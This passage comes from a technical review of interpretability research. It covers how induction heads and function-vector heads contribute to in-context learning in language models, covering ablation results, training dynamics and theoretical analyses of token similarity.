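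They then blocked this pattern in the 3% of heads with the highest scores. Accuracy with ten examples fell from 99.4% to 82.2%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 98.3%. But the block also stopped the heads from attending to labels. Every label follows a colon, so a head can find them with an exact match on the colon. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from matching categories.

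Other heads attend to one word and make a related word more likely, instead of a copy, as with "pen" and "writing". Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) call these semantic induction heads in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, they found 5 to 15 such heads for each of seven relations, including "part of" and "used for". Their test doesn't require the query token to match anything earlier in the text, so these heads resemble induction heads mainly in their output.

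A head can even output an operation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. It identifies heads that each pass on a different part of the operation "add one".

### Long texts and few-shot tasks

How much of in-context learning induction heads explain depends on how researchers define in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reserves the term for accuracy on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives a few examples. Olsson and colleagues instead measured the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference.

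The token-loss difference can be misleading because it compares two losses. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads increased the difference. They attribute this to the damaged model predicting ordinary text less well, which leaves more for the context to improve.

The token-loss difference also mostly reflects copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of tokens in their training text completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. When they measured the difference only at positions where copying can't give the answer, the sudden jump during training disappeared.

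Few-shot tasks often require an answer that isn't in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which a successor match can't supply. The examples show the task, and the model has to get the answer from its weights.

### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. Besides the word-pair task, they tested whether the models could recognise letter patterns such as "X H X H" (repetition) and "V D D D" (recursion). With ten examples, the accuracies were as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

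| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, recursion | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

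On ordinary language tasks, the benefit of in-context learning was measured as the gain in accuracy from ten examples over none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the 1% of Llama's heads that ranked highest as induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. For judging sentiment, removing the induction heads reduced the benefit by 113%, so the examples lowered accuracy. For detecting hate speech, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

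*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the predictions of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

### The case for function-vector heads

A function vector is a summary of a task, such as "give the antonym", which certain heads pass on. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the labels in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measure how much this restores the correct answer.

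Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector score and induction score. In the other five, the two top-2% groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing the heads with the highest induction scores can also remove some function-vector heads.

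To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the study removed each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

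Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, so some of the damage they found may come from heads that act as both. The two studies also used different kinds of tasks. A label such as "Foo" has no useful meaning outside the prompt, so the model must look it up there, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require knowledge stored in the weights. The studies have no models in common, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

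The comparison also favours function-vector heads because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers, but select induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested the heads on different tasks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. When they removed 9% of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off as the text went on, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens. The token-loss difference understates the importance of these heads because harm that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out. The other two models, which reused layers, relied more on induction heads for both few-shot tasks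 and late tokens.

Function-vector heads may also do a more abstract kind of matching. Researchers have described symbolic induction heads, which follow patterns such as ABA whatever the tokens are, and which largely overlap with function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the connection in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. With the seven symbolic heads switched off, accuracy with the vector was still 65% for ABA and 89% for ABB, so the vector could replace these heads partly for the first rule and completely for the second.

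### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Induction heads could still matter for few-shot learning if function-vector heads develop from them. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared.

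Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Some heads may instead do both jobs and attend to more varied tokens as training continues, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms in-context learning.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) also finds that heads change roles. In three models of about a billion parameters, some strong induction heads lost the pattern during training, while other heads acquired it. This turnover fits the conjecture but doesn't show what the former induction heads did afterward.

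Şahin and colleagues tested whether the early stage is necessary. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, but left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. Copying these tokens therefore no longer lowered the training loss. They compared this model with an ordinary one on copying and on 34 few-shot tasks that don't call for copying:

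| Measure | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that reached a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Copying random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example has the same answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of random tokens hardly affected copying, which stayed at 93.5%. Function-vector heads still formed in the model trained without repeated pairs, and its few-shot ability developed at about the same time as the ordinary model's. Function-vector heads can therefore form without a large group of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, because some matching remained.

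In a stricter experiment, Şahin and colleagues also left out tokens that completed a similar pair, such as one that differed only in whether "National" had a space before it. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. When no example had the same answer, average few-shot accuracy fell to 12.8%, below the ordinary model's 15.1%, although the new model did better on 16 of the 26 tasks with a clear difference. This result is harder to interpret because either suppressing approximate matches or losing half of the training signal may have hurt the model. The control with random tokens removed only 31.7% of tokens, so it doesn't show the effect of losing half.

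### From equal tokens to similar ones

Different tokens don't match in the theorems partly because their embeddings are orthogonal. Another reason is that Nichani and colleagues assume that renaming the tokens doesn't change the distribution of the data, so no two different tokens can be more alike than any other two. Natural text lacks this symmetry, because words such as "car" and "truck" occur in similar contexts.

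*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses how transformers learn these similarities through gradient descent. The model has several attention layers with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. All the weights start near zero and train together on natural text. Tokens start as orthogonal vectors, so any similarity between them must develop in the weights.

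Early in training, statistics of the text approximately determine the weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s\eta$ and reflects which token follows which. Over many small steps, the value matrices grow roughly as $(s\eta)^2/2$ and the merged query-key matrices as $(s\eta)^4/8$. The output matrix therefore develops first and attention last, much as in the analyses by Muşat and colleagues and Bietti and colleagues.

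The query-key matrices combine two kinds of information. One is which tokens tend to occur earlier in the context of a given token. The other is how interchangeable two tokens are. Apart from a correction that centres the values, the interchangeability of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$P(i)\,P(j)\sum_k P(k\text{ precedes }i)\,P(k\text{ precedes }j).$$

Suppose "car" follows "the" 50% of the time, "a" 30% and "red" 20%, and "truck" follows them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Multiplying the two words' proportions for each preceding word and adding the products gives 0.39 for "car" with "truck" and 0.38 for "car" with itself. If the two words are equally common, "truck" therefore scores slightly higher than "car" itself as a match for "car". This measure can support approximate matching, but it doesn't test whether two words are the same.

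The theorem covers only the start of training, at most 20 steps for sequences of 1,024 tokens and up to four layers. During this time all layers have roughly the same weights, so none has specialised in copying the preceding token. Im and colleagues found that the trained weights of an attention-based model stayed close to the predictions for longer than the theorem guarantees. These results give a plausible origin for approximate matches, but they don't explain how an induction head learns to compare the query token with copied tokens.

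The partial matching that D'Angelo and colleagues describe still requires identical tokens at each position that counts toward the match. Their circuit compares tokens using an identity matrix, which a table of similarities could replace. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, the embeddings of "National" with and without a space have a cosine similarity of 0.84. If the match score were proportional to this similarity and an exact match scored 6.8, the near match would get about a third as much attention as the exact one.

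### What a theorem would have to cover

With learned embeddings, the similarity between tokens can change while the attention weights adapt to it. Embeddings can also differ in length. If the query has length 1 and another token has length 1.3 and a cosine similarity of 0.84 with it, their dot product is 1.09, while the query's dot product with itself is only 1. A theorem would have to show that training, or a component such as layer normalisation, prevents such false matches. It also couldn't use the rotational symmetry that let Muşat and colleagues reduce their model to 19 numbers, because real words aren't interchangeable.

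Large models also have many similar heads. In a 3-billion-parameter model that Kapl and colleagues built up by repeatedly duplicating layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two early ones. If several heads make the same match, one of them can stop making it without much effect on the prediction. Proving that the heads' combined output converges would therefore be more useful than proving that each head's attention does.

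Residual connections add another difficulty, because they mix each token with the copy of its predecessor and the outputs of other layers. Disentangled transformers keep these parts separate, but may train differently from standard ones. If a 128-dimensional vector contains a copied token and 60 random vectors of the same length, and the head compares the query with the whole vector, a match score of 6.8 comes with random variation of about 4.7. Trained query and key matrices could filter out much of this noise, but one would have to prove that they learn to do so.

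The theory would need a further extension to cover few-shot tasks such as naming Egypt's capital, because the answer is in the model's weights and the examples only indicate which stored relation to use. Musat and colleagues include stored associations in their theory, but in it memorisation competes with matching. A theorem covering these few-shot tasks would have to show how the two work together.
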